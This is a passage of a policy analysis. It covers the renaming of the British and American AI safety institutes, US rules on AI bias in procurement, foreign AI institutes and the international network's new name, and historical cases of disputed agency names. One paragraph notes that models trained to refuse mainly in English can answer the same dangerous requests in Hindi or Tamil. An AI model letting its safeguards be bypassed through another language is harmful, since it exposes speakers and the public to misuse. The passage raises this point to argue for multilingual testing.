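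On July 23, 2025, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" (DEI) from its AI Risk Management Framework. The instruction appears in a section on protecting free speech and American values.

More than a year later, NIST had not published the revision. In August 2026 its website still carried the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), under a notice that a new version was in progress. The characteristics of trustworthy AI systems still included being fair "with their harmful biases managed". In July NIST was still advising organizations to prioritize workforce diversity, equity and inclusion when they manage AI risks, which is presumably the kind of passage the White House wanted removed. The new material that NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*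 page lists for 2026 is about AI in critical infrastructure.

The Action Plan's list does not mention harmful bias, so NIST could keep fairness in the framework and still follow the instruction. But in March 2025 NIST had already removed "AI fairness" from its agreement with research partners, so it may well cut more than the plan requires.

Also on July 23, Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must not favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI", and developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract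 because a vendor won't fix a violation, the vendor pays for removing the model.

FedScoop reported that a senior official called DEI the "main" target of the effort. The order's examples include a model that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers, the pope and Vikings in images. But its definition of DEI also includes "discrimination on the basis of race or sex". A model that marks down women's job applications therefore seems to violate the order, so the order keeps some of the older meaning of bias. The definition also counts "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as ideological concepts, although researchers use both to explain why such discrimination occurs.

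In December, the White House budget office told agencies how to carry out the order. Its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeated the neutrality principle but left out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor for its acceptable use policy, technical documentation, user guides and a way for users to report biased answers. An agency that wants more assurance may also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests. The guidance leaves that choice to each agency, although the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that vendors had to measure and disclose political bias.

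Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing rules. The Department of Energy (2026) explained the principles to its contracting staff in a letter dated May 8. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

Vought exempted agencies' work on general standards and testing methods. The American center therefore doesn't have to build its tests around the two principles, and purchasing offices are mainly responsible for checking for political slant, relying heavily on what vendors tell them. Some of the administration's allies disliked the policy. R Street's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* praised the plan overall but called its provisions on ideological bias unnecessary regulation.

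### Testing one model for discrimination and for slant

Suppose a government department wants a language model that can screen job applications and draft speeches. To test it for discrimination, a tester could adapt Coefficient's method and write eight CVs that differ only in the name, four with women's names and four with men's. The tester then asks the model 200 times to choose the best candidate. If the names make no difference, women and men should each come first about 100 times. Say that women come first 80 times and men 120 times. Dividing one rate by the other gives the disparate impact ratio:

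(80 ÷ 200) ÷ (120 ÷ 200) = 0.40 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.67

A ratio of 1 means equal treatment. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1 percent of the time.

To test for political slant, the tester could use pairs of prompts on political topics, as in Vought's example. One pair could be a request for a speech in favor of a higher minimum wage and a request for a speech against it. If the model refused the first request 10 times out of 200 (5 percent) and the second 60 times out of 200 (30 percent), that would look like a slant to the left.

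The two tests use similar arithmetic, but the tester knows the right answer only in the first. The eight applicants are equally qualified, and the law generally doesn't let an employer choose between them by sex. In the second test, someone has to judge whether the two speeches deserve equal treatment. Equal treatment is reasonable for speeches on the minimum wage, because informed people disagree about it, but it would be a bad standard for speeches on whether vaccines cause autism. A tester looking only for symmetry would mark down a model that refused to write the false speech, even though the order's truth-seeking principle would seem to favor the refusal.

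A model can easily pass one of these tests and fail the other, so a department that asked its vendor only for results on political topics would not learn how the model treats women's applications.

Tests for discrimination also involve harder choices when they use real people instead of invented CVs. The Open University's team had to choose among several mathematical definitions of fairness, and used two. Statistical parity compares how often the system flags students in each group. Equal opportunity compares how often it flags the students in each group who need help. If 40 percent of one group and 20 percent of another are going to fail, a system that flags exactly those students satisfies equal opportunity but violates statistical parity. So officials can't entirely avoid value judgments by testing only for discrimination.

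### Did the work move or disappear?

Kyle's claim that bias work continued elsewhere was true when he made it. But there is no evidence that any money, staff or tests moved from the institute to another body. The grant program was older than the institute and about to close, and the regulators already had their duties.

Britain's institute had done little work on bias and doesn't appear to have published a test for discrimination since February 2024, so the claim that Britain lost this work is also too strong.

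Britain mainly lost an opportunity to find bias earlier. Coefficient's team found that many commercial hiring tools were "black boxes", which outsiders could not examine or challenge. AISI can test some models before release, but the DSIT report doesn't mention similar access for the EHRC or the ICO. A regulator may therefore discover a bias that AISI could have found only after employers have started using the model.

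In the United States, the center, under any of its names, never published model evaluations that covered discrimination, so there was even less work on it to cut. NIST's general guidance on bias stayed online. The loss is clearer among outside researchers, because NIST changed its agreement with its partners. The procurement rules did create new work on bias, but mostly of a different kind.

Neither government seems to have published how many people worked on discrimination, or how much it spent on that work, before and after 2025. Without those figures, nobody can say whether the total effort in either country rose or fell.

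### Should one institute cover both?

There are good practical reasons to handle discrimination separately from weapons and loss of control. The King's College project needed clinicians and hospital records, which would be of little use in a cyber test. Different laws apply too. DSIT warns that some technical fixes, such as adjusting a model to favor disadvantaged groups, could count as positive discrimination and may break equality law. An institute of computer scientists could easily recommend such a fix without realizing it might be illegal.

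Separation may also protect a small agency from political fights. In March 2025, Alliance Defending Freedom requested every document from the American institute that had "bias" in the same paragraph as "AI" or "model". Statisticians use "bias" for any systematic error, so the request would have covered routine papers on measurement. But dropping discrimination as a topic didn't keep the American center out of politics, since it later graded DeepSeek's answers about Chinese history.

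The best argument against separating bias from safety is that the same model causes both kinds of harm. A writer for Tech Policy Press describes an unsuccessful attempt to make this point in the American institute's consortium by arguing that bias affects evaluation, red-teaming and AI-generated content. The consortium's working group on society and technology instead became the one on safety and security. The cardiac arrest model illustrates the overlap, because a system that misses warning signs in women is both biased and unsafe in the ordinary engineering sense.

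That model was too specialized for an institute that studies frontier AI, so a health regulator might be better placed to test it. But AISI already tests many of the general-purpose models that employers use to rank CVs. Coefficient's method takes 800 rankings per model, which is much less work than a cyber evaluation that runs for hours. AISI could run this test before each release and send the results to the EHRC, which would decide whether they are evidence of unlawful discrimination.

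## How did other countries and the international network name the task?

Britain and the United States appear to be the only countries that removed "safety" from the name of a national AI institute. Canada, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea kept the word, and Australia chose it in November 2025, nine months after Britain dropped it. But the word disappeared from the names of the network that links most of these institutes and the summits where the network began.

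The table compares the main bodies outside Britain and the United States. It includes China's association as a contrast, because the association is a group of research organizations rather than a government office.

| Body | Founded | Host | Legal basis | Risks or subjects stressed | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Under the national science and innovation council | No statute | Harmful output, fairness, privacy, security | In the network |
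| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | A state-funded research institute | Article 12 of the national AI law | Malfunction (including bias), misuse, loss of control | In the network, publishing |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre | No statute | Failures of whole AI systems in use | In the network, publishing |
| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Innovation ministry | No statute | Advanced AI, including CBRN and cyber risks | In the network, publishing |
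| India: IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 | IT ministry's IndiaAI Mission | No statute | Bias, deepfakes, local languages | Outside the network |
| France: INESIA | January 2025 | Prime minister's defense and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | No statute | National security, reliability of models | In the network, publishing |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025 | Industry department | No statute | Emerging risks of advanced AI | In the network, research agreement with Britain |
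| EU: AI Office | Early 2024 | European Commission | AI Act | Large-scale risks of general-purpose models, and AI rules generally | In the network, can seek fines |
| China: AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | Universities, laboratories and think tanks | No statute | Frontier risks, alongside development | Outside the network |

Only the South Korean and EU bodies have a basis in legislation. Japan could have given its institute one in its 2025 law on promoting AI research and use, but that law has a chapter on an AI strategy headquarters and none on the institute.

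### A name in South Korean law

South Korea opened its institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, and a month later the National Assembly passed a general AI law. The law calls for the science minister to set up or designate an institute to study AI safety risks, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. It took effect on January 22, 2026. In the version listed under the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), Article 12 covers the AI Safety Institute and Article 32 covers an obligation to ensure AI safety.

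South Korean legislators first amended the AI Basic Act in December 2025, partly to write in a new name for the presidential AI committee, as MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025) reports. They did not change the name "AI Safety Institute". Removing it from the law would take a vote in parliament, whereas the American center's name changed twice in sixteen months, once on a cabinet secretary's decision and once because of a presidential order.

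The law has done less to protect the meaning of safety. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, argues that the science ministry used its detailed rules to move the law away from a "safety-centric structure". The original structure protected the people an AI system affects, while the rules mainly protect its "users", who can include the businesses that deploy it. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists hiring among the law's "high-impact" uses, along with nuclear plants and medical devices. If an employer uses AI to choose among applicants, the developer's duties may therefore protect the employer more clearly than the applicant. Park led the drafting of a proposal to amend the law, so this is a participant's account, but it shows how a ministry can change the substance of a safety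 law while keeping its terms.

The South Korean institute's own staff had found the term unclear. *Definition and Scope of AI Safety*, by Yoo, Noh and Cho, offers a narrow definition and a broad one (Noh and Cho worked at the institute). The narrow definition is technical and covers a system's robustness, transparency and fairness. The broad one adds misuse, effects on society and developers' responsibility for damage. British ministers cut bias when they narrowed their own institute's work, but even the narrow Korean definition would include it under fairness.

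The institute had a place in the law but was not powerful. Its first director, Kim Myung-joo, said that it was not a regulator and would help Korean companies expand abroad. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* also reported a shortage of staff for international work, which it linked to the institute's position inside ETRI.

### Local harms in India, working systems in Singapore

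Araujo and colleagues observed in 2024 that Indian discussions of a safety institute focused mostly on AI's effects on health, education and agriculture, though they also acknowledged safety. The government still put "safety" in the institute's name, and planned to work through universities with an emphasis on Indian data and languages. It saw no need for a separate AI law, and its November 2025 guidelines, which Park quotes, leave AI's applications to existing laws and sector regulators.

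This emphasis on inclusion overlaps with British and American work. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests mainly in English, and the model answers the same requests in Hindi or Tamil. The product is less reliable for speakers of those languages, and criminals can use those languages to get around the safeguards. The international network agreed for this reason that tests should cover different languages and cultures, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

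Singapore kept the word "safety" with little sign of a public dispute. In May 2024 its government designated the Digital Trust Centre, which it had funded since 2022, as the country's AI Safety Institute. The institute's recent advice on testing is close to what engineers mean by safety. It covers the whole AI system, such as a chatbot connected to a company's records, rather than the model alone. According to the summary in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), testers should identify the relevant risks, build a realistic environment, and judge both the result and how the system reached it.

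A company that wants to sell such a system has its own reasons to want these tests, so businesses probably had less to object to. The same party has also governed Singapore since independence, so a partisan fight over a technical agency was unlikely.

Canada has more party competition, and its institute also kept the name. Park recounts that a bill setting general rules for AI expired when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. American opponents had treated safety testing and regulation as parts of one project, but Canada's institute continued after the bill failed.

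### The EU's legal powers

The European Union never called its AI Office a safety institute, although Araujo and colleagues note that the office has an AI safety unit. Unlike the British institute, the European Commission has enforcement powers over general-purpose models, which it gained under the AI Act on August 2, 2026. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

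In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying another part of the AI Act, its rules for "high-risk" uses, by up to 16 months. Park links this to a 2024 report on European competitiveness and to American criticism at the Paris summit. The delay became law in July 2026 and covers uses such as hiring, where discrimination is a central concern. The powers over general-purpose models started on schedule. The EU therefore postponed some of its protection against bias while going ahead with oversight of the most capable models. Britain had made a similar choice when it renamed its institute, but the EU's change was temporary and involved no new name.

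### One word for safety and security

The British renaming is hard to express in ordinary Chinese, because *anquan* means both safety and security. In *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, Zhao (2026) proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao*, which already describes guarding people and property, for security. Existing laws and standards would keep their names.

Zhao illustrates the problem with a self-driving car whose developers argue that they have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker might still bypass the check on a software update and change how the car perceives the road. If the documents use *anquan* for both hazards and attacks, reviewers may ask whether the list of hazards is complete without considering attackers.

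The French words *sécurité* and *sûreté* don't match the English "safety" and "security". *Sécurité* covers both road safety (*sécurité routière*) and national security (*sécurité nationale*). *Sûreté* usually refers to protection against deliberate attacks in aviation and against accidents in nuclear power. The full name of France's INESIA includes *sécurité*, which the British institute translates as "Security". "Safety" is also possible, although the French institute's link to the defense and security secretariat makes "Security" a natural choice. Canada's institute has "Safety" in its English name and *sécurité* in its French one, so if Canadian ministers copied the British change, they would need to alter only the English name.

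Korean has more separate words for kinds of safety and security than English does. Yoo and colleagues list *anjeonseong* (safety) and *boanseong* (the protection of systems and data) as separate terms. A third word, *anbo*, refers to national security. Korea AISI's *Release of the Third AI Safety Forecast Report* (2026) uses it in a scenario where countries split into rival blocs and put national security first in AI safety. A Korean translator of "AI Security Institute" would have to choose between *boan* and *anbo*, because the English word "security" covers both.

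The dispute over the English word therefore doesn't carry over directly into French or Chinese. A name containing *sécurité* or *anquan* is poor evidence that a government sided with either "safety" or "security". French and Chinese officials can still disagree about whether to study bias, weapons or loss of control, but they can't signal the outcome by switching between "safety" and "security" in a name.

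### From Safety to Action to Impact

The summits dropped "safety" from their name before any institute did. Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley in November 2023. The next meeting, in May 2024, was called the AI Seoul Summit, though governments there still signed a statement on cooperation in "AI safety science".

France then chose the title AI Action Summit for the Paris meeting of February 2025. Araujo and colleagues attribute the change to France's interest in innovation, and cite a French presidential page that already used that title in July 2024, four months before Donald Trump won the election. Tech Brew (2025) covered the new name together with Vance's speech and Britain's renaming, and wondered whether the shift in attitude outside Washington came from the Trump administration's cues, but the summit's title was chosen too early for that.

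India called the February 2026 meeting in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit, a title that suited its wish to discuss what AI would do for people in poorer countries. Each host picks a title for one event, so changing the title is much easier than renaming an agency. The titles still reflect a change in what governments wanted to talk about, and that change began while Joe Biden was president.

### The network drops "safety"

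US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at the Seoul summit, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and had ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In their mission statement, which Canada's ISED published as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the members described themselves as technical organizations that aim to "advance AI safety". The United States was the first chair. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists three starting subjects: the risks of AI-generated content, the testing of foundation models, and risk assessments for advanced systems.

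Thirteen months later, in the first week of December 2025, the members met in San Diego alongside a large AI research conference and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, reported the change on December 8 based on a draft document, and the UK government published a press release the next day. The official reason was a "re-focus" that reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the network's coordinator.

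Neither the press release nor the MLex report identifies who pressed for the change. The United States seems the most likely source, since its own center had dropped "safety" from its name six months earlier. The new wording also resembles American usage. The National (2026) reported that in May 2026 NIST renamed its AI Safety Consortium the Artificial Intelligence Consortium, with six groups working on "measurement science and evaluation". The Trump administration stayed in the renamed network, and the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* lists this as one point of continuity with Biden-era policy. Other members may have wanted to make it easier for the United States to stay.

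American pressure is a plausible reason for the network's change of name, but the change could have happened without it, because the old name had become a poor description of the members. By December 2025 only half of them (Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea) had an institute with "safety" in its English name. Britain had its own reason to prefer a neutral title, and France had never used the English word for its institute.

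The renamed network has worked mostly on methods. At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, it presented its first guide for outside evaluators, which covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and get a model to perform at its best. Its members still discuss dangerous abilities. In a related article, Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold test questions about weapons and details of successful jailbreaks.

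In early 2026, the network's members could not settle whether an evaluation needs a risk model, meaning an account of how the ability it measures could lead to harm. Without one, a tester can report that a model scored well on a chemistry exam, but not whether that would help anyone make a weapon. The new name could matter here, because a network for measurement can treat the link to harm as optional, which a network for safety institutes could hardly have done. If it does, governments may find its results easier to agree on but less useful for deciding what to do.

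### Did the institutes that kept the word do better?

Among national institutes, only the British and American ones moved away from the word "safety". The shift was more widespread among the summits and in the international network, and France did at least as much as the United States to start it.

Keeping the word "safety" brought no obvious advantage. South Korea's institute has a name that ministers cannot change alone, but it started short of staff. Canada's institute has C$50 million over five years, which per year is less than a tenth of the British institute's budget. After dropping the word, Britain went on to coordinate the network, while the American center lost much of its freedom to publish. None of the institutes that kept "safety" faced a new government that had campaigned against its predecessor's AI policy, so their survival is weak evidence of what would have happened to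 the word in Washington.

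## What happened to other scientific agencies with disputed names?

AI safety institutes are only about three years old, too young to show how a new name affects an agency over time, but some other scientific agencies have longer records. During the 1990s, American politicians attacked federal research on medical treatments, wildlife and gun injuries, and Congress handled each dispute differently. In 2020, British ministers decided to break up their public health agency during a pandemic.

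### "Policy" in health research

Congress created the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) in 1989 to study which treatments work and what they cost. Its duties included supporting clinical practice guidelines, which advise doctors on how to treat a condition. *AHCPR and the changing politics of health services research* (2003), a history of the agency's budget, reports that the agency faced little opposition at first but narrowly escaped abolition in 1995.

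A guideline on acute low back pain, issued in December 1994, caused much of AHCPR's trouble. Its expert panel found that most patients recover without surgery and that only a few need it early on. Some spine surgeons disputed the panel's reading of the evidence and formed a group that lobbied Congress to close the agency. The timing helped them, because Republicans had just won both houses of Congress and many of them associated the agency with President Bill Clinton's failed health care plan.

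The surgeons had an obvious financial interest, but the guidelines program also had real weaknesses. In 1995 GAO, the office that audits federal programs for Congress, testified that doctors were not widely using the agency's earliest guidelines. AHCPR had therefore made powerful enemies by issuing guidelines that few doctors relied on yet.

The final appropriation cut the agency's budget by roughly a fifth, from about $160 million in 1995 to about $125 million in 1996. Managed Care, a trade magazine, later reported that Congress had cut the budget in half.

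AHCPR ended the guidelines program in 1996. It began paying research centers to review the evidence on particular treatments, and left medical societies and insurers to turn the reviews into advice. The agency's authorization had lapsed in 1995 and it still relied on yearly appropriations, but its reputation recovered. In September 1999, the health insurers' trade association told the magazine Managed Care that it had been "very supportive of the agency".

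On December 6, 1999, Clinton signed the *Healthcare Research and Quality Act of 1999*, which renamed AHCPR the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). AHRQ's *Reauthorization Fact Sheet* explains that removing "policy" corrected "the misperception that the Agency determines Federal healthcare policies and regulations". Congress also repealed the agency's duty to support guidelines, three years after the agency had stopped writing them. Congress gave the agency new duties to work on medical errors, coordinate federal efforts to improve the quality of care, and report annually on quality and on disparities between groups of patients.

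The agency then grew quickly. AHRQ announced an appropriation of $205 million for fiscal year 2000, and by 2002 it had 282 staff and a budget of almost $299 million, more than twice its 1996 budget.

The name change probably helped only a little. A week before Clinton signed the law, the Institute of Medicine had estimated that errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year. Congress suddenly wanted research on patient safety, and AHRQ was the obvious agency to fund it. Both parties liked the word "safety" in this field. AHRQ had also stopped the activity that angered surgeons, who cared much more about that than about the word "policy".

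AHRQ's good name did not protect it from cuts in 2025. That March, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced a reorganization that would merge AHRQ into a new strategy office, then laid off the staff who administered grants. Allen (2026) reported in *Trump Has Quietly Throttled an Agency* that about 75 percent of AHRQ's staff had left or lost their jobs since President Donald Trump returned to office. Congress had appropriated $345 million for AHRQ for fiscal year 2026, to cover both grants and other work such as its large surveys. By late July, AHRQ had spent less than $15 million on grants and hadn't issued a new one in over a year. It told researchers in a letter dated July 15 that it was halting at least 104 existing grants. The count had reached 150 by August, according to AcademyHealth's *AHRQ Stopped Funding 150 Research Awards* (2026).

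Allen's account doesn't suggest that anyone objected to the words "quality" or "research". Allen describes the agency's work on patient safety as uncontroversial and notes that Trump and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., were cutting medical research across the department.

The cuts were also partly illegal, according to GAO's *Application of Impoundment Control Act to the Availability of Funds for Grants*, an October 2026 decision about the 2025 budget. Congress gives AHRQ its grant money as a lump sum, so the agency has wide discretion over which research to support, but it can't leave the money unspent. A president can withhold funds only in limited circumstances and must first send Congress a special message, which HHS did not do. GAO's finding did not bring back the grant managers, and litigation over the delayed money was continuing. In November 2026 Senate appropriators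 proposed a 2027 spending bill that supported the agency, according to AcademyHealth's *Senate Appropriations Bill Supports AHRQ and USPSTF* (2026), but Congress had also supported it in 2026.

### "Survey" in wildlife research

In November 1993, Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt created the National Biological Survey by moving biologists from several Interior Department bureaus into one research agency. Many of those bureaus also managed land or enforced wildlife law, and Babbitt wanted to keep the science separate from management and enforcement decisions. According to USGS's *NBS Act of 1993*, he created the agency by secretarial order, which needs no vote in Congress.

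The word "survey" had long been used for this work. The National Academies traced the idea to a Division of Biological Survey, which the Agriculture Department set up at the end of the nineteenth century. But by 1993 the country had an Endangered Species Act, and some landowners thought a biological survey meant federal biologists would walk across their property, find a rare animal and restrict use of the land.

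These worries came up in the House of Representatives in October 1993, during debate on a bill to give the Survey its own statute. According to the League of Conservation Voters' *1993 Scorecard Vote* (1993), opponents called the bill an invasion of private property rights, then attacked a provision that let unpaid volunteers help catalog plants and animals. The League, an environmental group, was hardly neutral. The House agreed to take up the bill by a fairly close vote of 238 to 188, but it never became law, so the Survey continued to operate under Babbitt's order.

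On January 5, 1995, the National Biological Survey became the National Biological Service. Milton Friend, who worked there, writes in *Conservation Landmarks* that the new name was officially meant to reflect the agency's mission more accurately. He doesn't mention that a new Republican Congress had convened the day before, but the timing suggests that Babbitt also hoped to calm landowners.

The National Biological Service worked hard to look harmless. Its chapter in the Interior Department's annual report for 1994, *National Biological Service*, described its advantages for "Bird-Watchers, Hunters, and Anglers". In one example, its scientists used DNA analysis to save fish worth more than $500,000 to the fishing industry. In another, more data on where the Nevada blue butterfly, a protected species, lived had allowed officials to put fewer restrictions on off-road vehicles. In the report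 for 1995, the agency added that it did not regulate land use or take advocacy positions that might compromise its research.

Congress still eliminated the Service in April 1996. It moved the work to the US Geological Survey (USGS) with $137 million for the year, about 15 percent less than the $161.8 million the Service had received in 1995. *Appropriations for FY1996* (Greenwood, 1996) records that the House and Senate budget plans of 1995 would both have dissolved the Service. Critics argued that Congress had never authorized it. They were right that it had no founding law, although its individual functions rested on some 21 other statutes.

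Congress told USGS to take the savings mainly from administration and to protect scientific capacity as far as possible. It also barred biologists from using the money for new surveys on private land, including aerial surveys to map protected habitat, unless the owner agreed. Programs could not rely on volunteers whom managers knew to be poorly trained. Opponents had complained about both issues in 1993, and changing "Survey" to "Service" had not addressed them, so Congress did so in the spending law.

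Most of the scientific work continued after the U.S. Geological Survey took in the biologists as a new division in October 1996. The LTER Network, a group of ecological research sites, reported that 16 science centers and the small research units on university campuses would continue.

In the same spending law, Congress kept USGS's basic programs at about their 1995 level and gave it the biologists as well, even though USGS had "Survey" in its name and was on a Republican list of agencies to abolish. The word alone was therefore not enough to get an agency closed. Mining research fared worse than wildlife research in 1996, although the Bureau of Mines was about as large as the Service and nobody disputed its name. Congress closed the bureau, set aside $64 million for the shutdown, and passed only some of its functions to other agencies.

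### Gun research and the rider of 1996

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began studying gun injuries as a public health problem in the 1980s. Its critics, led by the National Rifle Association, thought the research was a taxpayer-funded campaign for gun control. Representative Jay Dickey, an Arkansas Republican, said the CDC's recommendations on firearms showed an "emotional antigun agenda".

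Congress restricted how CDC could use injury prevention money with a rider, a condition attached to a spending bill, and left the names of CDC and its injury center unchanged. The Dickey Amendment, part of the fiscal year 1997 spending law, stated that none of this money "may be used to advocate or promote gun control". Congress has renewed it every year since, and in 2011 extended it to all of HHS.

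Accounts of what happened to the money differ. *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* states that Congress cut CDC's budget by exactly the amount the agency had spent on firearm injuries. The Congressional Research Service's *Firearms-Related Appropriations Riders* (2019) gives a more precise account. An early bill would have cut $2.6 million, the amount CDC had reportedly spent on gun research the year before. The final law left the total intact, but the accompanying report directed the same sum to research on brain injuries. Such reports aren't legally binding, but an agency that ignores one still has to ask the same committees for money the following year.

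The rider's wording bans advocacy and allows research. CDC officials told GAO in 2017 that they had always read it that way, but had limited gun research because of the lost money and because they had learned that further cuts were possible. Individual officials also had reason to be careful. Under federal law, anyone who willfully spends public money beyond what Congress has provided for a purpose can face a fine of up to $5,000 and two years in prison. The rider's word "promote" is vague. If a study found that a gun storage law saved children's lives, publishing it could look like promotion to a hostile committee.

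But the vague wording can't explain everything, because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, came under the same rider in 2011 but told GAO that it did not find the restriction so limiting. NIH and CDC behaved differently, probably because only CDC had already lost money over guns.

The decline at CDC was also delayed. According to PolitiFact's *Spending bill's gun research line*, the agency briefly kept funding some gun studies, and the money plummeted after Mark Rosenberg, who ran the injury center, lost his job in 1999. PolitiFact also includes a more favorable view of the rider, as a compromise that gave nervous lawmakers political cover to keep funding other injury research. *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* found that publications on gun violence began a decade-long decline around 2000. A study cited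 in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Omnibus Federal Spending Bill Explicitly OKs Gun Research* (2018) compared research on leading causes of death from 2004 to 2015 and found that gun violence received 1.6 percent of the funding its death toll would predict.

Some research continued elsewhere in the government, but it addressed different questions. *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research* describes how the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, kept funding gun studies after 1996. These studies tended to focus on deterrence and criminal investigation, whereas public health researchers study the social conditions that lead to shootings.

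Congress started funding the research again without repealing the rider. In 2018 it stated that CDC had authority to study the causes of gun violence. The following year it agreed on $25 million, split between CDC and NIH, which WABE's *After Two Decades, Congress To Resume Gun Violence Research Funding* called the first such funding in two decades. The research thus went from almost none to millions of dollars' worth while the restriction on advocating gun control stayed in place.

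CDC's *FY 2026 Operating Plan* shows $12.5 million for firearm research in both 2025 and 2026, even though a House bill would have cut that funding to zero, according to *House Republicans Defund Critical Gun Violence Prevention Programs* (2025) by the gun control group GIFFORDS. But CDC's violence prevention division lost about three-quarters of its staff in the 2025 layoffs, according to an estimate cited in University of Michigan's *CDC Data Is Helping Combat Gun Violence*. Safe States Alliance's *Safe States Applauds Bipartisan Call* (2026) reports that members of both parties were still writing to Kennedy about staffing at the injury center in September 2026.

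### From "public health" to "health security" in England

Public Health England (PHE), which opened in April 2013, ran laboratories and tracked infections, but it also worked on smoking, obesity and the gap in life expectancy between rich and poor areas. All of this counts as "public health". Critics on the right complained for years that the agency lectured people about sugar when it should have concentrated on epidemics.

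The coronavirus pandemic made that complaint much more damaging. In 2020 ministers and newspapers blamed PHE for the slow start to mass testing, although ministers shared responsibility for testing capacity. PHE itself miscounted deaths. Its figures for England included the death of anyone who had ever tested positive, even if they had recovered and died of something else months later. When the government corrected the method in August 2020, the official British total fell by more than 5,000.

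A few days later Matt Hancock, the health secretary, announced that a new body would replace PHE. He called it the National Institute for Health Protection, but by spring 2021 its name was the UK Health Security Agency. In October 2021 it took over PHE's laboratories and infection work and combined them with the national testing program. The work on smoking, obesity and health inequality went mostly to a new Office for Health Improvement and Disparities inside the health ministry.

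Ministers thus used "security" for the part of public health that deals with outbreaks and put the social part elsewhere, much as they later did when they renamed the AI institute and left bias to other officials. They also replaced "inequalities" with "disparities". British researchers normally write about health "inequalities", which implies that the differences are unfair, while "disparities", the usual American word, can mean just that the numbers differ.

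It's hard to measure how this affected either half. The new agency's budget is a poor guide because it inherited a testing program that cost billions of pounds and then shrank. Most of PHE's scientific work continued, often with the same people. The staff who worked on inequalities moved from an agency with its own chief executive and publications to a unit of a ministry. The government promised a major policy paper on health disparities in February 2022 and dropped the plan in January 2023. A stronger outside agency might have made that more embarrassing, but Britain had three prime ministers in 2022, and the government also dropped many other plans that year.

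The dispute over Public Health England (PHE) was mostly about its performance, and ministers would probably have reorganized it whatever it was called. The new names mainly show which part of PHE's work ministers wanted the public to notice.

### A blocked name and a recent one

In February 2010 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the National Weather Service, proposed a similar Climate Service. It would have brought climate data, forecasts and research from several offices into one, and NOAA requested no extra money for it. House Republicans suspected that it would become a platform for climate policy. In 2011 Congress barred NOAA from spending anything to create it. This prevented the reorganization and perhaps some gains in efficiency, but NOAA's existing offices went on producing the same temperature records and seasonal forecasts.

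The National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Colorado opened in 1977 as the Solar Energy Research Institute. President Ronald Reagan's administration cut its budget severely in the early 1980s but kept its name, and it took the broader title in 1991. On December 1, 2025, the Energy Department renamed it the National Laboratory of the Rockies, explaining that the government would no longer pick and choose among energy sources. Some of the cuts came before the new name, as the laboratory had laid off more than 100 people that May. It is too early to tell how much of its work on wind and solar power will last.

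### "Safety" on American roads

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has kept "safety" in its name since 1970. The 1966 law it enforces defines motor vehicle safety as performance that protects the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, and of death or injury when accidents happen. People can disagree about which risks are unreasonable, but the definition makes clear which harms count.

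NHTSA can also count those harms. Since 1975 it has kept a record of every fatal crash on public roads in the United States, which anyone can use to check whether the roads have become safer. In 1966 about 5.5 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove, and in 2023 the figure was about 1.3. Part of that decline came from better roads, stricter drunk-driving laws and better emergency medicine rather than from NHTSA.

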